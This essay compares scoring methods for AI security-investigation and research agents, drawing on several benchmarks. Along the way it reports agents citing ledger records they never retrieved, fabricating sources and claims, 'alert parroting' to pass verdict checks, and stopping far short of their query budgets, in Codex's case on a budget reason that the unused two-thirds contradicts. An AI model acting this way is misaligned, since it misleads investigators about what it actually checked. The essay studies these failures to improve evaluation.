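Comparing exact identifiers, such as times, file names and addresses, with a program takes almost no effort and gives the same result every time. But a small discrepancy between the answer key and the logs makes correct findings look wrong. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built part of their benchmark from a large set of attack logs published by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The times in the official account of the attacks were often seconds off from those in the logs. An agent that copied the correct time from a log would have failed an exact comparison with that account,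 so three researchers had to search the logs by hand for the matching entries.

Text overlap measures tolerate small differences in wording. ROUGE-L, a common one, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them, and compares its length with the length of the texts. Begimher and colleagues counted a finding as a match if this score exceeded 0.42. They chose that threshold because it agreed most often with human decisions. It matched them in 91.3% of cases, while human experts agreed with each other in 94.2%. Agreement might be somewhat lower on new reports, since they chose the threshold to fit those decisions.

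In an investigation, one word can make a finding false. If the key item is "The program sync.exe ran at 14:02" and a finding changes only the time, to 04:02, five of the six words match and the finding scores 0.83, about twice the threshold. "The program sync.exe never ran at 14:02" scores above 0.9. But correct paraphrases can score far below the threshold.

Formatting also affects these scores. Studiawan and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to search a timeline of computer activity for particular terms. Without an example of the search command, it got a perfect 1.000 on ROUGE-L but 0.847 on BLEU, a related measure that depends more on exact word sequences. In a search for suspicious events, its BLEU score was 0.147 without a list of keywords and 0.945 with one. Most of the remaining errors were in punctuation, such as four backslashes where the key had two. The 0.147 is hard to interpret because,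 as Studiawan and colleagues acknowledge, the model may have found relevant events and described them in other words.

A human judge can recognise a paraphrase and notice the word "never", but people are slow and don't always agree, so many researchers use a language model as the judge instead. Begimher and colleagues tried this and gave it up, partly because human annotators often disagreed with the model's decisions.

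Anand and colleagues had more success when they asked a model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the known facts of an attack supported an agent's explanation of it. Two of the researchers also rated 30 of the explanations. Their agreement with each other was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with the ratings they settled on was 0.58. The model was evidently no worse a judge than either person, but this reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the model.

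The LessWrong post *how good are slop vestigators* describes a more recent benchmark that relies almost entirely on a model judge. The researchers gave agents the logs of a wiki that a group of AI agents had used as a message board, and asked them to work out what had happened. For the answer key, they took 40 findings from a report by human investigators and dropped two that the logs couldn't establish. Claude Fable 5.1 scored each agent's report on how fully it covered each finding. Its scores were within 0.1 of the researchers' own in 26 of 30 cases, but the researchers had seen the model's scores before settling on theirs, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

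The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, scored 51.5% on a combined measure of coverage and summary quality. When the researchers raised the word limit from 3,000 to 5,000, coverage rose by about three percentage points on average and by six for GPT-6 Astra. The coverage score doesn't penalize false claims, so an agent risks little by writing more. Someone who wants to count both misses and false alarms would object to that, even though the benchmark has an answer key.

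### The same runs at 45% and 95%

The results for Mulder, the agent that won SANS's competition, show how much a score depends on the matching rule. Its developer ran it three times with each of three models on NIST's data leakage case and scored every report against the same 20 items in two ways. A "full match" means the report states the exact fact in the key, such as a serial number, file name or time. "Detection" means the agent found at least some related evidence. The table gives the median of the three runs, from the documentation of *mulder*.

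| Model | Full match | Detection | Claims that the key contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 95% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 90% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 75% | 20% |

With Claude Opus 4.6, Mulder typically stated nine of the 20 facts exactly and found something relevant to 19. Its score is therefore 45% or 95%, depending on the measure, and a critic or an advertiser could truthfully quote whichever suited them. Both measures rank the models in the same order, but Opus scores more than twice as high as GLM-5 on full matches and only about a quarter higher on detection.

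The right rule depends on what the reader will do with the report. NIST's *Data Leakage Case* (2018) involves two SanDisk Cruzer Fit USB sticks, with serial numbers 4C530012450531101593 and 4C530012450531106501. One is the company's authorised stick, and the suspect tried to leave the building with the other. A report that mentions only "a SanDisk Cruzer Fit" contains related evidence, which may be enough for a responder who needs to know where to look next. It wouldn't be enough for a disciplinary hearing, because it doesn't identify which stick the suspect used. But the strict rule would give no credit for a serial number with one wrong digit, even if the rest of the finding was correct.

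The lenient rule may also give credit for false statements. All the published false-positive figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests that they are shares of the 20 items, like the other columns. Opus had a median detection of 95% over three runs, with a range of 90–95%, so two of the runs must have scored 95%. By the same reasoning, two runs had contradicted claims at 10%, so at least one run had both. If the figures are shares of the items, that run had 19 items detected and two contradicted. Since there are only 20 items, the agent would have received credit for detecting at least one that it also got wrong.

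The 10% figure includes only claims that the answer key contradicts, so a false finding about something outside the key's 20 items would not affect it. The figure is better read as evidence that Mulder makes some errors on the main facts of the case than as a hallucination rate, meaning the share of all its findings that are false.

### Right verdicts with most of the facts missing

An agent can classify an alert correctly and still miss most of what happened. SIR-Bench, the set of 794 cloud-computing cases, tests for this. If an alert warns that somebody is using stolen login details, an agent could reword the warning, call it a genuine attack and be right without investigating anything. Begimher and colleagues call this "alert parroting". If only the verdict counted, an agent that did this on every case would be right 60% of the time, because 60% of the cases are real attacks.

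Their main protection is to score new findings separately. A finding counts as new only if it wasn't already in the alert, provides independent evidence about whether an attack took place, and required the agent to query a tool. In the stolen-login example, new findings might be which files the intruder opened and where the intruder sent them. They also check whether each verdict has enough support, assuming no attack occurred unless concrete evidence shows otherwise.

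The agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks, but it reported only 41.9% of the new facts that experts expected in those cases. The second figure may be too high. The paper breaks it down by type of attack:

| Type of attack | Real attacks | Share of expected new facts found |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 186 | 41.9% |
| Brute force (guessing passwords) | 135 | 35.7% |
| Misconfiguration | 100 | 25.2% |
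| Malicious file execution | 54 | 18.0% |

The overall figure of 41.9% equals the figure in the best row, but the other three rows should pull it down. Weighted by the number of cases, the four rows average about 34%. The paper also reports that the agent made at least five new findings in 68.4% of cases and at least three in 64.6%. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because every case with at least five findings also has at least three. The general result holds despite these errors. Whether the true figure is 34% or 42%, the agent usually reached the right verdict while missing more than half of the facts it should have uncovered.

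Begimher and colleagues attribute the agent's 18% coverage of malicious files to the benchmark's logs, which come from Amazon's CloudTrail service and don't record which programs ran on a machine. This is plausible, but security engineers were supposed to have removed from the answer key any facts that the logs don't show. If they removed all of them, gaps in the logs can't explain the low coverage, and if they left some in, the agent is unfairly marked as missing facts it couldn't have found.

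They also had to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Their answer is a weighted version of F1 in which recall counts for much more than the share of benign alerts that the agent dismisses. One reason is the damage that an undetected intruder can do. The other is that they think a missed attack is more likely to come from hallucination or superficial reasoning, whereas a false alarm usually reflects caution. They don't test this second claim, but if it's right, someone who worries about hallucination should also worry about misses. Writing $R$ for the share of attacks recognised and $D$ for the share of benign alerts dismissed, the score is

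$$F_3 = \frac{10 \times R \times D}{9D + R}$$

(The paper prints the formula with $R$ and $D$ swapped in the denominator. The agent's score would then be about 0.75, not the 0.942 that the paper reports.)

Based on operational data, experienced human analysts recognise an estimated 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of benign alerts, which gives a score of about 0.86. Those analysts worked under time pressure and on different cases, so this is only a rough baseline. The formula also penalises false alarms very lightly. An agent that recognised every attack but dismissed only 40% of benign alerts would score 0.87, slightly above the analysts, while raising two to three times as many false alarms. The real agent dismissed 73.4% of benign alerts overall, but only 47.8% of those about malicious files. A security team that is short of time might reasonably prefer a different weighting, but it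 can choose one only if the benchmark publishes both error rates.

### How many false alarms is one false alarm?

Anand and colleagues weight false alarms much more heavily. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios in which a model reads a computer's detailed activity logs. Depending on the scenario, the model either decides whether an attack took place or looks for a particular kind of activity, such as an intruder moving from one computer to another. Five of the benign scenarios come from false alerts that an existing detection program raised.

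The logs are too long for some models to read at once, so the researchers cut them into chunks, usually of 400 lines. When the task is to decide whether an attack took place, a model gets one true positive for an attack scenario if it flags any chunk, but a separate false positive for every chunk it flags in a benign scenario. This reflects how analysts work, since one alarm is enough to start an investigation, but each false alarm takes up their time.

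The table shows results for two tasks on the DARPA logs. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

| Model | Attacks recognised (of 5) | Benign chunks flagged (of 145) | Moves between computers found (of 19) | False reports of such moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 24 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 115 | 7 | 30 |
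| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 116 | 6 | 33 |

This table is probably the best argument for counting both errors. All five models have perfect recall on attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also raised the alarm on 80% of the harmless chunks. GPT-5 is easily the best at finding moves between computers if you count only false reports, but it missed 18 of the 19. F1 reverses that result, with 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.08 for GPT-5. I wouldn't want to rely on any of the models for that task, and the two counts show why for each one.

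As a side effect, the asymmetric counting makes the score depend on where the researchers cut the logs. When they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on logs from their own laboratory, it recognised all five attacks at every chunk size they tried. With chunks of 200 lines, it flagged 26 of 39 benign chunks, or 67%. With chunks of 1,600 lines, it flagged all seven benign chunks. The model had become less discriminating, but its F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.59 because it produced seven false positives instead of 26. F1 scores from this task are therefore comparable only if the chunks are the same size.

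The choice of denominator can also hide false alarms. When Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for moves between computers in the laboratory logs, it found all five and reported 11 that hadn't happened. Anand and colleagues divide the 11 by the 19,950 lines in the logs, which gives a false positive rate of 0.06%. An analyst who followed up the model's 16 reports would find 11 of them, or 69%, wrong.

Across the benchmark, false positives outnumbered misses, which gives some support to the claim in *witness*'s documentation. But most of the false positives seem to be overclaims rather than inventions. The researchers examined 19 that at least four of the five models shared, and in 18 of them the models had relied heavily on suspicious-looking names. In one case, the models found a real scheduled task called "clear_logs" and inferred from its name that an attacker was destroying evidence.

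The wording of a question can encourage the same mistake. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built a benchmark called SIABench partly from training exercises for security analysts. One exercise asked which address was responsible for the port scan (a search for ways into a computer), which implies that a scan took place. They changed it to ask whether there was any evidence of a port scan and, if so, which address was responsible. They revised other questions similarly, for a total of 229 questions about 25 incidents. Fixed questions also make scoring easier, because nobody has to split up a report or match its findings to items. But the agent can still infer from the questions where to look, so its answers don't show whether it would have checked for a port scan unprompted. And since all 25 incidents are real attacks, an agent that tends to assume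 the worst loses few points. Jajodia and colleagues test for that tendency separately, with 135 alerts, some genuine and some false.

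## The case for checking each finding against its evidence

The answer key in the example lacks the scheduled task, so the agent's true finding about it counts as a false positive. A scorer who opened the task's file on the disk would have seen that the agent was right. People who distrust answer keys want scorers to look up the evidence each finding cites and decide whether it supports the finding. The report's fidelity is the share of its findings that pass this check.

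Suppose each of the 12 findings that match the key cites a record that supports it. Those 12 and the scheduled task pass the evidence check, so fidelity is 13/16, or 81%, while precision is 12/16, or 75%. The two fabrications and the overclaim about the payroll files fail both measures.

### What answer keys get wrong

An answer key usually lists only what its author was looking for. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested language models that check answers for errors against source passages. The researchers had induced a particular false claim, and their labels recorded only whether each answer repeated it. Flagging an answer that avoided the claim therefore counted as a false positive. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false positives. In 22, the model had caught a different, real error. In two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. None was clearly a false alarm, though with only 25 cases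 the true share of false alarms could be as high as about 12%.

Other answer keys contain plain mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that reviews contracts. A program turned human reviewers' feedback into an answer key, but a bug made it record a contract as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The agent correctly reported that one contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, but because of the bug, this finding counted as a false positive. Another test item required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest agent can pass that item, so a perfect score would be suspicious.

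Benchmark errors can be common. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) re-examined an agent's failures on a benchmark of database work and attributed 33.0% of the mismatched columns to the benchmark. In one column, all 178 values were exactly 100 times smaller than those in the answer key because the agent had used the right formula but a different scale. In 12 of 81 failed tasks, the agent had made no errors.

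Writing the known answers more carefully helps only up to a point. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on agents that look for security holes by attacking systems, warns that if an answer is very specific, a scorer can reject an agent that found the same hole by another route. A vague answer makes it hard to tell whether the agent found that hole or just one of the same kind.

Gaps in the key harm precision more than recall. If the key lacks some true facts, recall still usefully measures how many of the listed facts the agent found. But precision counts every finding outside the key as false, which penalizes thorough agents most because they find more of the facts the key's author missed. This is why most people in this group would still use the key to count misses, but not to decide which findings are false.

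### Right answers without an investigation

An agent can also match an answer key by guessing. *GroundEval* (2026) asked an agent questions about a collection of records without giving it access to them. The agent still earned a substantial score on questions about what a person could have known and questions about cause and effect, largely by picking up cues in the phrasing. Its score was close to chance only on questions about whether something was missing from the records.

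Intruders often clear logs before they leave, so an agent that had read enough about past attacks could report that "the intruder cleared a log" without opening one. In the example, that guess would have counted as a true positive, but in the next case it could be false. Scoring against the answer key would catch the guess only when it was false, whereas asking the agent for the log entry would catch it in both cases.

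### A verifier that never sees the key

ABF-Bench, the benchmark built on the Bybit theft, uses one program to decide whether the evidence supports a finding and another to decide whether the finding is in the answer key. Yu and colleagues tested agents on 31 tasks drawn from the trail of stolen money. In each task, the agent starts from accounts that hold stolen funds and has to report where the money went. Depending on the task, it is limited to between 98 and 510 ledger queries, roughly twice as many as a program that already had the key would need.

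The agent reports operations, each made up of one or more movements of money, and cites ledger records for each operation. An operation may be a simple transfer, an exchange of one currency for another, or a crossing from one ledger to the other. The verifier looks up the cited records and applies a fixed rule for that type of operation. A currency exchange requires a receipt and an execution trace, which is a log of each step the exchange's software took. A crossing requires the deposit on one ledger and the matching payout on the other.

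The verifier then returns one of three verdicts. "Valid" means that the records satisfy a rule and support every movement in the operation. "Invalid" means that the records contradict a movement or that the operation breaks the reporting rules. Any other operation is "indeterminate", usually because some evidence is missing. The verifier has no access to the key, so an agent can still pass if it proves a movement with different records from the ones the researchers used, or proves a movement that the key lacks.

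Finally, a grader compares the valid operations with the key. Let $G$ be the set of movements in the key, and let $M$ be those that the agent recovered, meaning that it reported them in a valid operation and had retrieved every record it cited for them. The three scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|M|}{|G|}$$

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{valid operations}}{\text{all operations reported}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{movements in valid operations that are also in } G}{\text{all movements reported}}$$

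An indeterminate operation lowers fidelity as much as an invalid one. A verifier like this would probably label the example's payroll overclaim indeterminate, because the log entry about the USB drive neither proves nor disproves that someone copied the files. The invented address could get the same label, since no record mentions it. Fidelity therefore counts fabrications and overclaims together, so measuring how often an agent invents things requires a separate count of fabrications.

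### The results

Yu and colleagues compared three agents with three tracing programs that use no language model and follow outgoing payments in a fixed order. The breadth-first program looks at every payment one step away before going a step further. The depth-first program follows one trail to its end before starting another, and the greedy program always follows the largest amount. The scores are averages over the 31 tasks.

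| Agent or program | Recall | Fidelity | Precision | Share of query budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABF harness (GPT-5.5) | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 47% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 33% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 16% |
| Breadth-first tracer | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 92% |
| Depth-first tracer | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 87% |
| Greedy tracer | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 88% |

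The researchers built the ABF harness themselves. It gives the agent a working memory for listing confirmed operations and open leads, and a few rules, such as to continue until no leads remain. It runs the same model as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the difference in recall (0.75 for ABF and 0.47 for Codex) comes from the software around the model.

The breadth-first tracer beats every agent on recall, and the ABF harness did better than it on only seven of the 31 tasks. The tracer's recall is 0.88, or 0.91 without the runs that crashed and scored zero. It costs nothing in model fees, while the harness spent an average of $9.40 per task. The recall scores are disappointing for anyone who hoped they would show the value of language models in tracing stolen money.

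### True movements that lower precision

Nearly everything the breadth-first tracer reported was true (fidelity 0.98), but more than a fifth of it earned no credit (precision 0.78). The gap arises when stolen money reaches a custodial service, such as a cryptocurrency exchange that holds its customers' money in its own accounts. The service pools the deposit with other customers' money in a common account. The ledger shows the later payments out of that account, but only the service's internal records show whose money each one carried. The answer key therefore stops at the deposit, so the tracer gets no credit for reporting later payments, even when they are real.

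ABF-Bench names some of these services in the instructions and leaves the agent to recognise the others by their behaviour. The tracer cannot recognise the unnamed ones, so it carried on into the service's own payments. Those payments are the 367 movements mentioned earlier. The verifier accepted them because the money did move as reported, but the grader gave no credit because they aren't in the key. By a rough calculation, they account for most of the gap. The keys of the 31 tasks contain 2,044 movements, 88% of which is about 1,800, and 1,800/(1,800 + 367) is 0.83. Other unmatched movements and the averaging by task presumably explain the rest.

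The agents did much better here. Yu and colleagues looked at the unnamed services that each agent or tracer had reached and could have continued past. The ABF harness stopped at 89% of them, the other agents stopped at three-quarters or more, and the tracers stopped at none.

This result is a reason not to replace precision with fidelity. The scheduled task in the example belonged in the key, but the key's author forgot it. The 367 movements were left out on purpose, because following them doesn't help to find the stolen money and an investigator who received them would waste time on other customers' payments. Fidelity gives full credit in both cases and precision gives none, so neither score distinguishes them. A person has to look at the unlisted findings to tell which were forgotten and which are irrelevant. ABF-Bench makes the number of true but unlisted findings available, which at least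 shows how many there are to look at.

### Citing records without opening them

Claude Code's recall is 0.10 under the benchmark's rules, which count a movement only if the agent retrieved every record it cited for it, and 0.54 without that condition. Every task's instructions require the agent to cite only records it has retrieved, but in 29 of its 31 runs Claude Code also cited records it hadn't, so most of its correct movements didn't count. It had usually seen those records as one-line entries in a list of an account's activity and never opened them in full. It may have filled in the rest from memory of a famous theft.

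Applying the same condition to fidelity would lower it too, but ABF-Bench calculates fidelity from the verifier's verdicts alone. The verifier looks up every cited record itself, whether or not the agent did. On that basis, 95% of Claude Code's operations were valid. If an operation must also rest on records that the agent retrieved, the figure drops to 23%, while the ABF harness and Codex stay at 98%.

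The choice of count also changes which commercial agent looks better. Codex almost always opened the records it cited, so the lenient count would barely change its recall of 0.47, leaving it behind Claude Code's 0.54. Someone who only wants to know where the money went could reasonably prefer the lenient figures, since the cited records did support most of what Claude Code reported. But an investigator has to be able to say how they know something. An agent that describes records it hasn't read will probably do worse on a case where its guesses are less accurate, and its report wouldn't look any different. For an investigation, 0.23 is therefore more informative than 0.54, which is a strong argument for logging what an agent retrieves.

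### Agents that stop too soon

All three agents stopped with more than half of their queries unused. In one run, Claude Code declared the task complete after 17 of the 428 queries it was allowed. Codex declined to follow further payments because doing so would use too much of its budget, though two-thirds of it was left. In its runs, the ABF harness closed its open leads and submitted.

Most of the movements the agents missed were in branches they never examined. Those branches held a quarter of all the movements in the keys for the harness, and more than half for Codex. The agents weren't slow. After a quarter of the budget, the harness had read the records for 39% of the movements in the key, compared with 35% for the best of the three tracers, chosen with hindsight for each task. The tracer overtook the harness only after 54% of the budget, by which time the harness had usually finished.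 When writing its report, each agent left out at most 2.5% of the transfers whose records it had read. Nobody has measured how much the agents would have found if made to continue.

The fidelity column shows none of this. The ABF harness, Codex and the breadth-first tracer all score 0.98, although Codex found about half as many of the movements as the tracer.

### A source that exists and a source that agrees

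The verifier in ABF-Bench can apply fixed rules because ledger records have a fixed format. Most sources are ordinary prose, so a checker has to read them. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) used this kind of checking on language models that answer questions about law, medicine and research. They asked each model up to 250 questions per field, followed up twice, and told it to cite a source for every factual claim. A second language model searched for each source, read the full text where it could, and judged whether the source existed as cited and whether it supported the claim.

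One of their examples concerns SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model cited the real SimpleQA paper but claimed that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers should not change over time. Checking only whether the cited paper exists would have missed this error.

The table shows the results for research questions. The last column is the share of all claims that failed either test minus the share whose source failed the existence test.

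| Model | Source doesn't exist as cited | Source doesn't support the claim | Source exists but doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Web search removed most of the invented sources from both models' answers, but for GPT-5.2 it barely changed the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. Because many more of its sources were real, the failure rate among claims with a real source still fell, from about two-thirds to about half. Readers who only check that the links work would learn very little about whether the claims are true.

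Part of the reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which may explain some of the difference between them. The judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims that two people had also checked, it agreed with them on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the judgements about support, where the two people agreed with each other on 92.5%. An error rate of around one in eight is tolerable when half of the claims fail, but too high for measuring an agent that fails on 2%.

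HalluHard's headline figure, 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, also needs some care because it averages rates measured in different units. In the first three fields, the rate is the share of claims that fail. In the fourth, programming, it is the share of whole answers with at least one invented package or function.

Both of these models date from 2025, but later work on deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, finds a similar gap. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) concludes that working links and relevant pages can hide factual errors and give readers a false sense of trust. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes results from two other benchmarks. In one, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search.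 In the other, which used 100 tasks drawn from real traffic at the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% on citation quality. The benchmarks' tasks and scoring differ too much for these numbers to show a trend.

### Three ways to fail a citation

"Supports" can mean several things. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* divides the question into three tests, each of which a language model carries out with a written rubric:

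- Faithfulness: does the source actually support the claim?
- Completeness: does the text give the source's full message, or only the convenient part?
- Sufficiency: is the source strong enough evidence for a claim of this kind?

The USB finding in the example fails on sufficiency, because a log entry that shows a drive is not enough to support an accusation of theft. The finding "sync.exe ran at 14:02" would fail on completeness if the log entry also recorded that the program crashed immediately. The finding would be faithful to the entry but would mislead a reader who wanted to know what the program had done. Completeness here concerns a single source and does not measure recall, so an agent could pass all three tests with only one finding.

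NIST built a research agent to try the tests on. The agent writes a report from documents that people have chosen, and the tests run on each citation, either while the agent works or afterwards. A log next to the report records each verdict and the reason for it, so a reader can see which passage the agent relied on and why the judge accepted it. NIST describes this as early research and has asked engineers and compliance officers for suggestions. Its description doesn't include figures on how often the verdicts are right. Those figures matter because HalluHard's judge did noticeably worse on support than on existence, and sufficiency seems harder to judge than either.

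### Letting an agent correct the key

If a scorer checks the scheduled task and finds that it is real, the sensible next step is to add it to the key. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, turned this into a procedure called audit-then-score. They used it for programs that check the claims in deep research reports, where the key says whether each claim is supported and gives a reason. It works as follows:

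1. The program being tested, called the challenger, judges every claim.
2. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its evidence and a written argument.
3. An auditor, who may be a person or another program, compares this with the reason already in the key and changes the key if the challenger has the better case.
4. The challenger gets its score from the revised key.

Huang and colleagues adopted this procedure after an experiment with conventional answer keys went badly. They asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in reports on their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged 60.8% of those correctly. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143, so a specialist who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists were evidently too trusting, and a key made from their labels would have marked many false claims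 as true.

The same people did much better as auditors. After they ruled on three rounds of challenges from successively stronger programs, the key was right on 90.9% of the hidden claims. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, by members of the same team, explains that an auditor compares two concrete arguments, while a person labeling a claim from scratch has to find all the evidence first.

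A persuasive program can talk an auditor out of a correct answer. Huang and colleagues report that this happened on 2.8% of the hidden claims, but it could only happen where the expert had been right and the program wrong. Their percentages imply 23 such claims, and the experts switched to the wrong answer on four of them, or about one in six. On another 16 claims the expert and the program were both wrong, and the audit corrected none of them. The procedure still fixed far more errors than it introduced, because the experts also accepted 32 corrections that were right.

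A program can also score higher if it helped write the key. The challengers in the last two rounds were versions of the researchers' fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval, which then scored 83.4% on the finished key. The best rival using the same model scored 69.1%. The researchers acknowledge that repeated revisions can fit the key to a challenger's tendencies, and they plan a new expert review whenever changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. DeepFact-Eval also did well on benchmarks it hadn't helped build. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it agreed with the key 84.6% of the time. After examining the disagreements, the researchers raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. By that estimate, about two-thirds of its apparent errors were problems with the key.

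In the running example, an accepted challenge would add the scheduled task to the key, bringing it to 21 items. Precision would rise from 12/16 to 13/16, and recall from 12/20 to 13/21, or 0.62. Every other agent's score on the case would need recalculating. An agent that had found all 20 original items but not the task would drop from perfect recall to 20/21. Anyone publishing scores therefore needs to state which version of the key they used.

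The work takes a lot of expert time. DeepFact's benchmark took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. Most of this went into the first set of labels, which a conventional answer key would also have needed. The three rounds of auditing took about a third of the time.

### Objections and replies

An agent can cite a genuine record, quote it correctly and still misinterpret it. In AuditBench, some models found a scheduled task called "clear_logs" and concluded that an attacker was destroying evidence. They could have pointed to a real record if asked for evidence, and a checker that is itself a language model might make the same mistake and approve the finding. A check should therefore cover the inference as well as the record, as NIST's sufficiency test is meant to, but then somebody has to measure the error rate of the judge who applies it. ABF-Bench avoids this problem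 by using fixed rules instead of a judge.

Few fields have such rules. A public ledger keeps every record permanently, gives each one an address and stores it in a known format. Even so, Yu and colleagues left out the question of who controls an account, and any attempt to match deposits with withdrawals by guesswork, because ledger records can't settle either. On an office computer, people could probably agree on which records show that a program ran, but they would find it much harder to agree on which ones show that an employee meant to steal a file. Supporters of fidelity can answer that many findings are simple, so a program can check those and a person can check the rest. The two groups should then have separate scores, because in a combined score a few unsupported accusations could go unnoticed among dozens of verified timestamps.

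Huang and colleagues point out that a source can support a claim and still be wrong. A research paper may be outdated, or the agent may have picked the one study that agrees with it. In an investigation, the logs themselves may be false, because an intruder who can clear a log can also alter one. A finding based on a forged entry would have perfect fidelity. An agent can reduce this risk by comparing records from different sources, and a checker can require it to do so. Neither can rule out a careful forgery, but an answer key would expose one only if the people who carried out the attack wrote it, since a key based on the same logs would contain the same false fact.

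The most serious objection is that fidelity doesn't account for missed findings. The tricks that lower a fabrication rate also raise fidelity. A report with a single true finding scores 1/1, and padding the example report with 14 trivial true findings raises its fidelity from 13/16 to 27/30, or 90%. ABF-Bench therefore makes recall the primary score and reports fidelity beside it, and the results for Codex make fidelity alone hard to defend. Recall still requires an answer key, so distrust of keys can't justify getting rid of them.

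Findings that something is absent need a different kind of check, because an event that didn't happen leaves no record to cite. *GroundEval* checks where the agent searched. In one of its worked examples, an agent reported that a record didn't exist when it was in the collection the agent was supposed to search. The agent had never fetched the record or searched any of the places it needed to, so it could truthfully have reported only that it didn't know.

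## The case for rewarding an agent that says it cannot tell

The log in the example shows a USB drive at 14:10 but not what anyone did with it. An agent that reported the drive and added "undetermined whether anyone copied files" would have told the responders everything the evidence supports. People who want to reward restraint consider this the right answer and object that most scores give no credit for it. Recall scores "undetermined" the same as silence, so an unsure agent has a reason to guess.

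The score determines how unsure the agent can be and still gain from guessing. The example report has 12 true positives among 16 findings, and the answer key has 20 items. Suppose the agent considers adding a 17th finding, which has a probability $p$ of matching one of the eight items it missed.

| Score | Without the guess | Average with the guess | The guess pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 12/20 | (12 + p)/20 | p is above 0 |
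| F1 | 24/36 | (24 + 2p)/37 | p is above 1/3 |
| Precision | 12/16 | (12 + p)/17 | p is above 3/4 |

Under F1, adding a finding that is probably false can still raise the expected score. Under precision, a finding helps whenever its probability of being true exceeds the agent's current precision, so a careless agent can gain from less likely guesses than a careful one can. Neither metric accounts for how much harm a false finding would cause.

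### Why guessing wins on most tests

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that one reason models still make things up is that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, and developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods. On such a test, "I don't know" is never the best response, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. In the example from OpenAI's article of the same name, a model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point if it guesses 10 September, and no chance if it admits it doesn't know.

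Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors.

Their 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA:

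| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. This is good evidence that scoring by accuracy favours guessing. It is plausible that such scoring also teaches models to guess, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test this by training the same model under two scoring rules.

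### A price for wrong answers

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and print it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the agent's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. Both sides contain $-pt$, which cancels and leaves $p > t$, so the agent should expect to gain from answering only if its confidence is above the threshold.

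Take the question of whether someone copied the payroll files to the USB drive, and suppose the agent is 60% sure that someone did. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. Answering "yes" is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the agent should answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points and "yes" is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The follow-up has the correct figure.)

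Examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add a recommendation that the question itself should state the penalty. An agent can't weigh a penalty it doesn't know about, and developers would otherwise keep arguing over the right threshold. The follow-up also shows that giving $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, since it only rescales the scores.

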